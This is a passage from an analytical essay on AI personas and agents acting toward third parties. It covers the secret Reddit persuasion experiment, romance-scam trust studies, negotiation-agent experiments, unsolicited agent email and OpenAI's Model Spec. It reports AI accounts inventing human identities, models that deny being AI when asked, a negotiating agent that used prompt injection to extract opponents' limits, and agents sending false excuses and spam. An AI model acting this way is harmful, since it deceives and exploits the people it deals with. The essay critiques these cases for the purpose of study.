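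For each post, their software chose at random among three ways of writing a reply. The generic version gave the models only the post. The personalized version also gave them the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third version used a model fine-tuned on comments that had won deltas. The software drafted 16 candidates, and another model picked one through a knockout tournament. The account then posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. A researcher reviewed every comment for harmful content.

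| Reply | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Fine-tuned on past winners | 9% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary human comments | 3% | 2–3% |

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers analyzed only 478 because the rest were later deleted. This would inflate the success rates if people who change their minds are less likely to delete their posts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. If every delta went to a different post, 13% of the 1,061 posts received one, which is still well above the human rate. Deletion therefore probably doesn't explain the result, although the two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same comments.

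The comparison with humans also somewhat favors the AI, because many ordinary comments are presumably written quickly, while each AI comment had won a tournament against other drafts. Still, the personalized replies did better than about 98% of the forum's experts, users with a long record of winning deltas. The personal profiles added little, since the generic replies did almost as well.

Several accounts claimed personal experiences that none of the people running them had reported having. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, one that argued against Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and one that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. According to The Decoder, another claimed to have been a surrogate mother when arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy.

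Who wrote a post matters when the post offers personal experience as evidence. A claim to have "seen firsthand" what happens at a shelter is a reason to believe something only if the speaker has been there. If the speaker is invented, readers give weight to evidence that doesn't exist and have no way to notice. One reader who commented on Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) asked why authorship matters, since the words had the effect and everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym anyway. That is a fair point about arguments whose steps readers can check, but it doesn't apply to testimony.

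The researchers did not compare comments that invented an identity with comments that didn't, so it is unknown how much of the persuasion came from the invented identities. A follow-up study could remove the personal claims from half the comments, leave the arguments unchanged, and use volunteers who know that some of the comments are AI-written.

### The forum's objection and the university's response

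The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after they had finished collecting data. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify the breach. The moderators called the experiment unauthorized and filed a complaint with the university. One of them told Retraction Watch that the accounts had also broken Reddit's rule against deceptive impersonation, and that the forum is happy to help researchers who ask first.

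People who know they are reading AI-written comments may respond differently, so the researchers had a reason not to tell each poster. But they could still have asked the moderators for permission. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the same forum, which avoids experimenting on people without their knowledge. Claiming to be a rape survivor is the hardest part of the deception to defend, because the experiment, as described, did not need that claim, even to hide that a comment was AI-written.

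The deception also affected people who never received a reply from the accounts. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. A real survivor who tells her story there now has to persuade readers that she is not a bot. Members of the groups that the accounts impersonated have a separate complaint, because strangers may have formed a view of them from experiences that a model made up.

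The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended the project, saying that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate to the importance of the findings. After Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands", the university promised stricter reviews and the researchers decided not to publish. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding.

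404 Media also found that the instructions for profiling posters falsely stated that the posters had given informed consent, and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy. Swissinfo reported that Blonski, a Swiss data protection official, was concerned that the profiling might have broken the law.

### Whether people trust an AI that they think is human

Deception can do more damage when a persona builds a relationship with someone than when it tries to win an argument. In romance-baiting, for example, a stranger befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then steers them towards a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from such operations. Most were low-level workers, and many of those workers were victims of human trafficking. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked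 on finding targets and winning their trust, almost entirely by text. From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said they used ChatGPT every day.

The researchers then tested whether a model could win someone's trust by itself. For a week, 22 participants chatted on WhatsApp with two partners they believed were people. One was a person with six hours' training, and the other was an agent running mostly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an invented life story and software that added typing errors and delays. Both followed a plan based on real scammers' methods but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

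Participants trusted the agent significantly more than the human overall (p = 0.007), and the difference was clearest for emotional trust and felt connection. The agent's advantage in reliability could have been chance (p = 0.076). About 46% installed the app the agent recommended, compared with 18% for the app the human recommended.

In a group of 22, those percentages amount to about ten people and four. Gressel and colleagues report no separate statistical test for this gap, but a rough one is possible because the same people met both partners. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the agent, then six people obeyed only the agent and nobody obeyed only the human. A split this uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time if the partners were equally persuasive. If even one participant obeyed only the human, the figure rises to 7%, above the usual 5% threshold for statistical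 significance. The human also recommended a puzzle app while the agent recommended a productivity tool, and some people may have had more use for one than the other.

The human partners were also a weak comparison, because they were university staff who chatted as part of their regular work, not experienced fraudsters under threat of violence. Participants sent the agent 70% to 80% of their messages, but this may only be because it was more available, not because it was better company. The trust result is fairly convincing evidence that an AI can make friends under a false identity at least as well as an ordinary trained person, but much weaker evidence about how many people would hand over their savings.

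*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of presenting an AI as human. In two randomized studies, 492 people took part in a text version of a procedure that helps strangers become close quickly. Either people or a language model had written the replies in advance. In emotional conversations, participants felt closer to the model than to the human partners, but only when the researchers labelled the model as human.

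A persona's owner therefore benefits from hiding the AI, at least in emotional conversations, and the benefit depends on the other person being mistaken about whom they are talking to. A short exchange with prepared answers is very different from a friendship, so the size of the effect outside the laboratory is uncertain.

### When help with writing becomes a false identity

Most people would condemn someone who uses an assistant to pose as an invented lover. They are less sure about a real man whose assistant writes his messages, because nearly everyone accepts some help with writing, such as a friend correcting a job application or a secretary wording a reply. This help doesn't deceive readers about anything important, because the person who signs the words means them and will answer for them. The same is true when an assistant turns a tenant's angry notes into a clear letter, since the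 landlord still knows who is complaining and about what.

A message can mislead its recipient even if the user approved the text, because people also use messages to learn about the sender. An editor who asks for a writing sample cares whether the sender writes well, while a landlord reading a tenant's message does not. A woman deciding whether to meet a man from a dating site wants to know whether he is funny and whether he listens to her. If an assistant wrote his jokes and remembered her sister's name, she is mistaken about both, even if his photograph and job are real.

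A useful test is whether the recipient would still rely on a message in the same way if she knew how it was written. If the man asks his assistant to fix his spelling, she probably wouldn't mind. If it drafts every reply and he picks the ones he likes, she learns something about his taste but little about how he converses. If it chats with her overnight while he sleeps, she thinks she is confiding in him, but he isn't there. The assistant has then misled her about who she is talking to, even though it uses his real name.

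Lies about other things, such as a rival offer in a negotiation, are a separate matter because they would be lies even if the user typed them himself.

One difficulty with this test is that recipients may be prejudiced against AI. *LLM or Human?* (2026) reviews the evidence on labels. In one study, people rated identical texts far more highly when they were labeled as human-written. In 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people and organizations are trusted less when they disclose that they used AI. Rae found that readers trusted the quality of a text just as much when its creator had used AI, but thought the creator less qualified and less hard-working.

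A rule that every assisted message must carry a label would burden honest users, especially those who most need the help, such as a tenant writing to his landlord in his second language. The landlord has no legitimate interest in how hard the tenant worked on the letter. If a recipient wrongly assumes that a message was written without help, I would count that against the sender only where effort, skill or attention is part of what the exchange is for, as it is with a love letter. Expectations will also change, and if people come to assume that an assistant drafts most business mail, a sender who doesn't mention it won't be deceiving anyone.

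A request for help with wording reveals little about whether the user is running a scam. Workers in the scam compounds routinely paste a draft into ChatGPT and ask it to make the text sound, for example, like an "upper-class professional". A job applicant might make the same request. The lie is in the life story attached to the draft, which the model may never see.

In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) point out that agency law, which governs arrangements in which one person acts for another, also considers the third party who deals with the representative. She needs to know whom he acts for so that she can decide whether to do business, and so that the right person is liable if something goes wrong. They argue that developers of shopping agents should include this kind of disclosure in their definition of an honest system.

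They distinguish between knowing that an AI is involved and knowing who is using it. A ghostwritten email names the user but hides the software. With MJ Rathbun, everyone could see that it was an AI, but nobody knew who ran it. Knowing he was dealing with a machine helped Shambaugh very little, because he still had nobody to complain to.

### What disclosure repairs

Telling people that they are talking to an AI corrects their belief that it is human, so they can leave or discount a story about working in a shelter. Disclosure also seems to remove the extra closeness that Kleinert and colleagues observed.

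Disclosure has to come early. After the week of chatting, Gressel and colleagues revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. Some had had doubts during the week but talked themselves out of them. One had asked the agent whether it was using AI and accepted its answer. Afterwards she said, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." Disclosure at that stage protects her from the next request, but it doesn't prevent the loss of the friendship.

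Recipients can't rely on asking whether they are talking to an AI, either. Gressel and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the same human persona, then asked each model five ordinary questions, including "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the 300 answers disclosed that it came from an AI. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may disclose this more often, but a user who wanted to deceive someone could choose an older one.

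Other wrongs remain after disclosure. A label did not help Drew Crecente, and it would not have protected the woman whose address Florence gave his bots. A labelled account can still be used to abuse people. A labelled comment could also be based on a guess about the reader's ethnicity and politics, made without her consent. The label would at least make her more cautious about the argument, but she could not object to the profile unless she knew about it.

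### Disclosure and likeness law

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with disclosure and likeness in separate statutes, and the statutes place their duties on different people.

| Rule | In force | Whom it binds | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50, on systems that interact with people | 2 August 2026 | The developer, which the Act calls the provider | Fits chatbots better than drafts that a user sends himself |
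| EU AI Act, Article 50, on deepfakes and some published text | 2 August 2026 | The deployer | Does not cover personal, non-professional use |
| California's bot law | 1 July 2019 | Whoever uses the bot | Covers only deception meant to sell something or influence a vote |
| California's companion chatbot law | 1 January 2026 | The company that operates the chatbot | Protects the person who uses the chatbot, not people she writes to |
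| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | 1 July 2024 | People who publish an unauthorized voice or likeness, and suppliers of tools made mainly for that purpose | Leaves out the makers of general-purpose assistants |
| California's law on digital replicas of the dead | 1 January 2025 | Whoever makes or distributes the replica | Covers realistic voices and images in films and recordings, for people whose identity had commercial value |

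The European duty on developers is the broadest. They must design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. The same article requires developers to mark generated content in a form that software can detect. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, gave companies with systems already on the market more time to do this. These marks may help a platform filter posts, but they are not much use to someone reading a message on her phone.

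The Act requires deployers to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. But someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional purpose is not a deployer under the Act. These duties therefore don't apply to the man who lets his assistant court a woman overnight, and they probably don't apply to a hobbyist with an agent like MJ Rathbun.

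California's bot law applies to private users, but only when they intend to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive that person in a sale or an election. It would not cover most of the ChangeMyView comments, which weren't meant to sell anything or win votes. It also would not cover someone who used a bot to fake a friendship only for company. It might cover a romance-baiting scam once the scammer asked the victim to invest, although ordinary fraud law already covers that.

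It is doubtful that likeness laws would have helped Drew Crecente. His daughter was not a celebrity, and the bot was text beside an old photograph, not a realistic imitation of her voice or face in a film. Tennessee's law fits his complaint better because it protects everyone's likeness, not only that of famous people, but it is only one state's law. Its rule for toolmakers would probably not cover a site like Character.AI, where users can create characters based on real people or invented ones.

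## Agents that negotiate with and write to other people

People in a negotiation expect the other side to work against them, while people chatting with a persona they take for human rarely do. A woman haggling over a used car knows that the seller wants more of her money, so his agent can leave her worse off without wronging her. Companies already use automated systems to negotiate. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) mentions that in 2022 Walmart adopted an automated platform to renegotiate supplier contracts that human negotiators could not feasibly have handled one by one.

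### What the user sets and what the other side loses

A user who hands a negotiation to an agent can set a goal, a limit price (the worst price he would accept), a style, such as friendly or stubborn, and the tactics the agent may use. The tactics might include bluffs, false deadlines or invented rival offers. Many users will presumably set only the goal and the limit and leave the rest to the model. In a consumer-market experiment reported in *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) told buying agents to get the lowest possible price within a budget and to "apply effective negotiation strategies". Like the vague goals in the Köbis study, such an instruction leaves room for dishonesty that nobody asked for.

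The other party may get a worse price, no deal, or a deal she accepted because of a lie. If Mill is right about competition, only the lie is clearly wrong. Keeping quiet about one's limit is not a lie, since each side expects it of the other. Inventing a rival offer is a lie, because the buyer relies on it to judge what the car is worth and what will happen if she refuses. Saying "I can't go above 90" when one's limit is 120 falls between the two. Experienced traders discount such statements, but a person selling her late father's car may take them literally.

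### A price example

Suppose a seller would accept 80 or more for a bicycle, and a buyer would pay up to 120. The seller's gain is the price minus 80, and the buyer's is 120 minus the price. Each one's expected gain is their gain multiplied by the chance of a deal.

| Seller's agent | Price | Chance of a deal | Seller's expected gain | Buyer's expected gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 100 | 0.95 | 19 | 19 | 38 |
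| Aggressive | 110 | 0.70 | 21 | 7 | 28 |
| Deceptive | 115 | 0.95 | 33.25 | 4.75 | 38 |

With the aggressive agent, the seller's expected gain rises from 19 to 21, while the buyer's falls by 12. If the aggressive agent closed as many sales as the moderate one, its higher price would transfer 9.5 from the buyer to the seller. Because it closes fewer, the buyer loses another 2.5 and the seller loses 7.5, a total of 10 that goes to no one.

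The seller will prefer the aggressive agent as long as it closes more than about 63% of sales (19 divided by 30). If it closes between 63% and 95% of sales, the seller gains, but he and the buyer together lose.

The deceptive agent tells the buyer about a rival offer that does not exist. It closes as many sales as the moderate one, so the total stays at 38. Someone who judged settings only by the total would miss that this agent is the only one of the three that wrongs the buyer.

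The buyer can respond with an aggressive agent of her own. Suppose two aggressive agents settle at 100, but only 40% of the time, so each side expects 8. That is still better than the 7 she would get by staying moderate. Neither side gains by switching back alone, even though together they now expect 16 instead of 38.

### Whether style changes the outcome

All of those figures are invented. To find out how instructions affect negotiations, Vaccaro and colleagues recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for negotiating agents, then had every agent bargain with every other in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease and a job offer. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so model strength could not explain any difference in their results. Another model scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and a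 focus on one's own interest). One researcher checked some of the scores.

Warmth mainly affected whether agents reached a deal. The regression for the chair sale implies a deal rate of about 55% for an agent with a warmth score of 0 and about 73% for one with a score of 100. Dominance had no measurable effect on the deal rate. When agents did reach a deal on the lease or the job, dominant ones got slightly better terms and warm ones slightly worse. Raising dominance from 0 to 100 added about 41 points to a base of roughly 1,800. In the chair sale, where price was the only issue, neither trait had a measurable effect on the terms of completed deals.

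The price example is therefore only partly right about aggression. People did lose deals because of an agent's style, but the cause was coldness rather than assertiveness. An owner could ask for an agent that is both firm and friendly, and the other side would then avoid many of the failed deals.

The dominance score also mixes firmness with dishonesty. One prompt that scored 100 told the agent to lie about deadlines and exaggerate the competition. A high warmth score does not guarantee honesty either. One prompt that scored 95 for warmth told the agent to appear selfless while trying to get a table for free.

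The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, planting commands in a message so that the other side's model would obey them as if they came from its own user. Opposing agents revealed their bargaining positions, and the agent then resisted any offer worse for it than the terms it knew they would accept. This is closer to reading someone's private papers than to hard bargaining, and it wrongs the other side even if every statement in the message is true. The agent with the best overall results relied on careful preparation. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for its own gains and the 97th for the other side's satisfaction.

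Opposing agents gave the prompt-injecting agent some of the lowest satisfaction ratings in the competition. The ratings seem mainly to reflect whether there was a deal, because satisfaction after a completed chair sale hardly varied with the other agent's style. The low ratings are therefore not evidence that the opposing agents could recognize a bad bargain.

### Whether a stronger model changes the outcome

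Zhu and colleagues kept the instructions the same and changed the model. They had nine models buy from and sell to one another, using 50 real products ranging from electronics to real estate. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the buyer knew its budget and only the seller had an estimate of the wholesale cost.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much money users lose when a weaker model negotiates for them, using the 39 negotiations that every pairing they studied had completed. When DeepSeek-R1 bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer got about 6% off the retail price. Compared with that result, weaker buyers facing DeepSeek-R1 paid 1% to 2% more, and weaker sellers facing it accepted 7% to 14% less. Because the sample included real estate, an extra 2% came to almost $30,000 on average. The sellers' figures measure the price received, although the paper describes them as a fall in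 earnings. A seller's costs would stay the same, so his profit would fall by a larger proportion.

Some of the losses came from incompetence. Several buying agents revealed their budgets when the seller asked, then paid more than the listed retail price. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went over its budget in about 12% of cases. A seller who had only told his agent to maximize profit would collect this money without learning where it came from. If a shop assistant took advantage of a confused customer this way, most people would call it exploitation, even though the customer had disclosed her budget herself.

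Buyers with the largest budgets also got discounts nearly nine percentage points smaller than those with the smallest budgets. Part of this gap is automatic, because a buyer who can spend only the wholesale price has to get a large discount or walk away. But the gap still gives users a reason to state a budget below what they can afford.

None of these agents represented real people, so the experiment could not test whether the losing side would notice. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with agents that traded real goods for real people. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell and how it should bargain. Each had $100 to spend. Their agents then traded on Slack, the company's messaging system, without asking anyone to approve deals.

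Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus runs counted, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Opus, the stronger model, got better prices than Haiku. On average, an item sold for $2.68 more when Opus was selling and $2.45 less when Opus was buying. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

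The people with the weaker model showed little sign of noticing that it was weaker. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they and the other participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run. That split could easily be chance, but it also fits with people noticing the difference slightly. The difference may have been hard to notice because an item like a broken bike has no list price to check against.

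Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or for how much. Sellers who asked for aggression got about $6 more, but they had also named higher asking prices in their interviews, which explained almost all of the gap.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Participants chose their own bargaining styles, whereas Anthropic assigned the models at random. For aggressive buyers, the estimate was 56 cents more per item with a p-value of 0.778, which implies a 95% range from about $3 less to $4.50 more. That range includes an effect as large as that of the better model. Anthropic also cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra that found prompting does affect how well agents perform.

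| Experiment | Did style matter? | Did model strength matter? | Did the weaker side notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Yes for reaching a deal, slightly for the terms | Not tested | Not tested |
| Zhu and colleagues | Not tested | Yes | Not tested |
| Anthropic | No clear effect | Yes | Little sign of it |

The findings on negotiating style conflict less than they appear to. Much of the trading in Project Deal was haggling over the price of a single item, and dominance had no measurable effect on price in the chair sale either.

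Agents can also make false statements without being told to deceive. One agent in Project Deal apologized for a slow reply by falsely saying it had been busy moving into a new place. It was arranging an outing with a colleague's dog, so the excuse didn't matter, but the same habit could mislead a landlord choosing a tenant. Another participant asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. The agent pleaded that it "ain't got much" and talked a $75 bike down to $65. Nobody could have taken the cowboy literally, but the same plea in plain English would be a lie if the buyer had $100 to spend.

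On this evidence, a rule against aggressive bargaining styles would do little to protect the other party. A rule against lies and prompt injection would protect them more, while still letting anyone bargain hard. Neither rule would address the advantage of having a better model, which is like having a better lawyer in a dispute. That advantage may be a good reason to worry about inequality, but it doesn't justify restricting what users tell their agents.

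### Unsolicited messages

A buyer has agreed to negotiate, but an agent can also write to people who have no dealings with its owner. Most of the burden on them is the time it takes to read the message. A personal letter used to take longer to write than to read, which limited how many anyone sent. An agent removes that limit. A user might spend a minute having an agent write to 500 strangers, and if each of them spends two minutes on the message, together they lose almost 17 hours.

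Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, reports a sharp increase in promotional emails that seem to come from people telling an agent to find 500 writers or YouTubers and send each a customized message. He thinks this is worse than a mass mailing because it is "fundamentally dishonest". These messages also take longer to deal with than a mass mailing, which can be deleted at a glance, because a recipient has to read some way into a message about her own work before she realizes that no person wrote it. The speed of agents adds to the problem. The AI Weirdness post *It's 11:00 pm. Do you know where your AI agent is?* describes six emails that its author received from one agent within a minute.

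The best-documented case comes from AI Village, a project in which AI agents, each with a computer and an email account, pursue open-ended goals set by the nonprofit Sage. In Christmas week of 2025 the goal was "Do random acts of kindness." Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the project's logs to reconstruct what followed. On Christmas Day an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 looked for programmers to thank. It found an address for Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, through a trick that exposes the email addresses of GitHub contributors. About six minutes after logging the address, it sent him a thank-you email. It had already written to the creators of two other programming languages, and Linus Torvalds was among the candidates for the next message.

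Pike wrote that he could not remember the last time he had been so angry. The email clearly stated that it came from an AI, but this disclosure did not prevent his anger. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own summary, the agents sent hundreds of such emails that week and changed course after two recipients complained.

AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that in an earlier two-week period, the agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists, most of which contained factual errors. Many never arrived because the agents had made up most of the addresses. When their goal was to reduce global poverty, they emailed more than 50 charities, and AI Digest records no replies.

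Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, replied to Willison that the time wasted was probably minimal, though he had the agents told to stop sending unsolicited email. He may well be right about the time, since even 300 emails at two minutes each would take 10 hours, spread over 300 people. But Willison objects to the project letting agents contact strangers without human review, and he thinks only a person should decide to take up a stranger's time.

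Willison considers a later experiment worse. An agent that ran a café in Stockholm sent suppliers repeated emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own orders. It also applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police had to send the application back. Pike could have deleted his email unread, but suppliers and permit officers are paid to deal with whatever arrives.

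Open-source maintainers are in a similar position, and some have begun to restrict what people can send them. In January 2026, curl, a data-transfer program that many other programs use, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws. Geerling (2026) says in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* that poor AI-generated reports had reduced the share of useful submissions from 15% to 5%. At those rates, curl's maintainer Daniel Stenberg had to read about 20 reports to find a real flaw, up from about seven. GitHub has since let projects turn off pull requests, a stricter measure than matplotlib's rule that a person must be involved. Geerling, who manages more than 300 projects, expects many projects to use this option.

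### Harm that appears only in total

Stenberg's percentages show how many small harms can add up to a serious one. Suppose that each report takes the maintainer two minutes to read and a useful one is worth 20 minutes to him. When 15% are useful, a report is worth three minutes on average, so it makes sense to read them all. At 5%, a report is worth only one minute, and he does better to stop. He breaks even at 10%. Each worthless report takes two minutes of his time and barely changes the percentage, but together they can make him close a channel that was worth keeping open. Honest researchers then have no one to read their reports, and everyone who uses the software loses the benefit of what those researchers would have found.

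Agents also tend to pick the same people. AI Weirdness attributes the unsolicited mail to its author being easy to find in a search for "AI writers", and the AI Village agent chose some of the most famous programmers alive. Many users share one model, so their assistants are likely to suggest similar names. Suppose 30,000 users each told an assistant to thank ten programmers this week, and the messages were spread evenly over the same 1,000 people. Each recipient would get 300 messages and need 10 hours to read them at two minutes each, though few would have minded getting one polite note.

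Sometimes the users have not customized the assistant. Willison (2026) quotes Jason Koebler of 404 Media, who says ChatGPT increasingly tells people with ordinary technical problems that they have found something newsworthy and that his newsroom can help. Each person sends one reasonable email on what looked like good advice, so no sender can see the pattern that the newsroom sees and OpenAI could see.

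A developer that judged each setting separately would miss this harm, just as it would miss the harm to clerks who have to answer a million queried bills. Two minutes of interruption may annoy someone, but ten hours in a week would set back their interests, especially if they are an unpaid volunteer. The developer therefore has to ask what would happen if a large share of its users chose the same setting.

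### Sending limits, fees and opt-outs

Companies that sell agents have little reason to solve this on their own. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models who should control an agent that works inside a user's account. If the user has full control, the agent's supplier does not bear all the harm from congestion and lost privacy, so it spends too little on preventing it. If the platform has full control, it can shut out useful agents to protect its own business. Zhang and Xu prefer a conditional right: the platform must admit agents that meet a standard, including limits on how fast they act, and may refuse the rest. Riedl and Desai complain that computer science has neglected the people an agent deals with, and this model has a similar gap, because it counts only the harm to third parties and gives them no say in where the limit is set.

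A sending limit should count new recipients rather than messages, since people usually welcome replies to something they wrote. With a limit of 20 strangers a day, the campaign of 500 messages would take 25 days, and complaints might reach the owner before it ended. The limit would not protect the 1,000 programmers, because each of the 30,000 users stays well below it. Protecting them requires counting the messages each person receives. A large mail provider could hold back agent messages to anyone who has already received ten from strangers that day, though this would sometimes hold back an important message.

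Removing an agent's email account would not be enough to enforce a limit. Willison points out that the AI Village agents could have used a web browser to register a new one, so the project also had to instruct them.

A fee would make the sender take the reader's time into account. If her time is worth $30 an hour, a message that takes two minutes to read would cost him $1 to send, and the 500 messages would cost $500. Someone who expected ten cents' worth of business from each message would give up, while a tenant with an urgent complaint would probably pay. But he shouldn't have to pay to complain, and the companies that send the most could most easily afford the fee. A deposit that the recipient returns if she welcomes the message would be fairer, but mail services would have to agree on how to collect it. Stenberg changed the incentives more simply by no longer paying for reports. This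 deters people who only want the money, but honest researchers also go unpaid.

Opt-outs let each recipient decide whether to receive messages, but they normally take effect only after a message has arrived, and each of the 30,000 senders can claim that theirs was the first. A shared register that every agent had to check would fix this. After the complaints, the AI Village agents instead built a prototype opt-in service for people who want to receive messages of appreciation. Opt-in protects recipients almost completely, but requiring it for all messages would also stop an agent from warning a maintainer about a real security flaw.

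Some recipients already block agents by cruder means. *An anti-AI bot just permanently domain-blocked my marketing outreach*, published by Easton, is a marketing agent's account of how a newsletter's bot permanently blocked its domain. An agent's account of its own treatment is weak evidence, but such a block would also stop any person who writes from the same domain. DB Pro, a software company that received two agent-written emails, predicts an arms race between agents that imitate people and filters that detect them, in which a typing error could count in the sender's favour.

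emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* takes a stricter view, that an email is almost certainly spam unless someone made a human-level decision to send it. This is too strong for a restaurant booking, but it suggests a sensible rule for strangers, which is that the owner must approve each first message to a new person. At 15 seconds each, approving 500 messages would take him just over two hours, so he would have to give up some of his own time in order to take other people's. A tenant with one letter to send would lose 15 seconds. The rule would work less well if owners approved messages without reading them, and hardly at all if the product gave them a button to approve all 500 at once.

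## How developers set and enforce the limit

A ban on inventing rival offers, or a rule that owners must approve each first message to a stranger, takes effect only when a developer builds it into a model or product. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow such documents, reports that OpenAI released the first version in May 2024 and has updated it regularly since.

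OpenAI announced the newest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The company rebuilt the document on five values: staying faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and transparent, supporting human agency, and acting with care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, who may be third parties. How much protection third parties get depends on which rules a user can switch off.

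### Which rules a user can change

Each rule in the Model Spec and each message the model receives has an authority level. The levels below come from the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025). The blogger thezvi compared that version with the new one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

| Level | Where the rules come from | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
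| Root | The Spec only | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in a system message | Only OpenAI |
| Developer | Developers, plus some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI; developers can explicitly change the defaults |
| User | Users, plus some defaults in the Spec | Anyone higher; users can explicitly change the defaults |
| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Users and developers, even by implication |

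A developer here is a customer who uses OpenAI's models through its programming interface (API). Text from a tool, such as a web page or incoming email, has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some.

To apply the levels, the model first collects every instruction that might be relevant. It drops any that a higher-level instruction contradicts or a later message at the same level replaces, then follows the rest. A user's standing instruction to "be blunt and never back down" overrides a guideline about polite style, but not a root rule against breaking the law. A letter to the user's landlord may be curt, but it should not contain an unlawful threat.

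The landlord has no place in this hierarchy. If he replies "stop writing to me" to a user's agent, the model receives his message as text from a tool, which has no authority. There is good reason for this, since otherwise anyone could take over an agent by sending it an email. But it leaves third parties entirely dependent on rules that others have written for their benefit.

OpenAI puts as many rules as possible at the guideline level, to avoid being paternalistic. In the 2025 version, the root rules mostly concern catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaking the law and undermining the hierarchy. According to thezvi, the new version puts more emphasis on the exposure of private personal information. James Florence's chatbots exposed such information when they gave strangers a woman's home address.

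OpenAI also commits that in the products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, customization and personalization should never override any principle above the guideline level. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that users can explicitly override user-level defaults, because a custom instruction is both a customization and an explicit request. OpenAI may mean that users can switch off a user-level default with a direct request, but not through a personality menu or an inferred preference.

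OpenAI encourages developers who use the API to follow the commitment but does not require them to, subject to its usage policies. A hobbyist who connects his own agent to an OpenAI model through the API counts as a developer. He therefore has more freedom than someone chatting with ChatGPT, even though an agent that publishes by itself can do strangers far more damage. The root and system rules still apply to him.

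### Roasts, lies and side effects

In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks the model to roast him. The model can provide the insults because he wants them and is their only target.

A roast of a colleague is different because she has not agreed to it. The root rules would stop the model from writing one that exposed her private details or broke the law, but they would not obviously stop a cruel but lawful joke about her haircut. Whether the model writes that joke depends on weaker defaults and on how it applies the value of care. That approach is reasonable for a single joke, but less reasonable for a bot built to mock her every day, which can do serious damage even if each joke is lawful.

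The new version deals more directly with lying to other people. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* gives the example of a user who tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means. Customer service explains that only bereaved travellers are exempt. ChatGPT must not invent a death in the family. It has to report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

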